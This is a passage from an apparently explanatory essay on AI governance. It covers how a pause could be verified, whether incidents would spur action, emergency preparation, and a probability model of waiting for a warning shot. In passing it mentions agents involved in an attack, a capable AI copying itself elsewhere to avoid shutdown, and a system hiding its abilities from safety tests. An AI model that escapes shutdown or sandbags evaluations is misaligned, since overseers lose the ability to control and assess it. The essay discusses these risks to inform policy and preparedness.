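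Verification also gets harder as a pause goes on, because countries keep adding chips. In one example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind the leader would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Limiting new chips would reduce this problem, but the two countries would have to negotiate that limit too.

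Countries would find it difficult to set all this up in the weeks after an incident, when public support for a pause might be at its highest. The monitoring plan would probably have to come first, as it did with the nuclear testing pause of 1958.

### Whether any warning would be enough

Supporters of an immediate halt to developing more capable AI have proposed a framework for judging whether a warning shot will lead to effective action. Their definition of a warning shot includes harm from deliberate misuse. On their account, the event must be likely to happen early enough for people to respond, and it must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further development instead of making them want more AI. A suitable policy must also be ready, as in the comparison of past crises described earlier.

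They applied these criteria to several possible disasters and found weaknesses in all of them. A pandemic started with AI's help would be terrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. AI would probably also help scientists find treatments, which would make people less hostile to it. Military uses of AI might impress governments more than alarm them.

An AI-driven attack on essential services would be easier to attribute. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused shortages and panic buying without any advanced AI. But people already expect cyberattacks, and the obvious response to a worse one is to use more AI for defence. The framework concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, and that policymakers should act without waiting for one.

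The paper's grades are rough judgments by people who already wanted a halt, and they don't cover rogue AI systems, the case most relevant to a loss of control, which the paper leaves for later work. By the paper's criteria, the July attack did well on attribution, because OpenAI identified its own agents, and it surprised even specialists. It did badly on viscerality because hardly anyone felt the harm. The attack turned some people against fast development, including many AI company employees, but the bill that was ready in Congress probably exempted it.

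### Preparing for a warning

Some of this could change before the next incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that companies arrange in advance for outside experts to help in an emergency and hold regular exercises so that staff remember earlier close calls. Firms that rent out computing power could prepare to cut off a system that was spreading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) proposes that governments develop ways to pause particular AI research in data centres, which would come closer to slowing development than a power to switch off finished products. The paper also warns that if the power to pause research were badly designed, a government could abuse it by holding back every company except one it favoured.

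Other preparations are still research questions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks which warnings would persuade which decision-makers, how people could shut down a capable system that had copied itself elsewhere, and how a response to one incident could address the wider danger. Researchers and officials could also write down in advance what they would conclude from ambiguous events, so that those events would be harder to explain away.

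People who prepare for warning shots may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence or even stage an incident. That would be dangerous in itself, and if others found out, they would be less likely to believe a real warning. Realistic demonstrations are less risky if researchers run them in secure conditions and openly explain the setup.

### The case against waiting for an incident

A government that waits for an incident before it slows down accepts the risk that the first one is terminal. It also accepts the risk from later ones if the first doesn't persuade it. Suppose that racing continues until a failure is either terminal or leads to a slowdown that ends the danger. Let *q* be the terminal share and *s* the chance that a survived failure leads to a slowdown. The chance that a terminal failure comes first is

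*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*]

If *q* is 5 percent and each of the five steps has a 70 percent chance, *s* is 17 percent and the chance of a terminal failure is about 24 percent. If better preparation raises each step to 90 percent, the chance of a terminal failure falls to about 8 percent. Even if every survived failure led to a slowdown, that chance would still be 5 percent, because the first failure could be terminal.

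The ability to slow down might also disappear before an incident persuades anyone to use it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that restraint will become harder as chips spread and as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI. If a company releases a catastrophically dangerous model for anyone to download, governments can't recall it. Governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, so Barnett recommends taking relatively cheap steps now to keep restraint possible later.

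The usual objection to slowing down now is that governments rarely accept large, certain losses to avoid a danger that many people doubt. A promise to slow down after a serious incident is easier to make, because someone who expects no such incident also expects never to have to keep it. To deter racing, the promise might also need to include liability or prize-sharing, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes.

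Governments could combine the two approaches by triggering a pause when a system shows a dangerous ability in a test, before it causes any harm. The tripwires described above work this way. They would still miss a system that hid its abilities, and the tests would have to be more secure than those of summer 2026.
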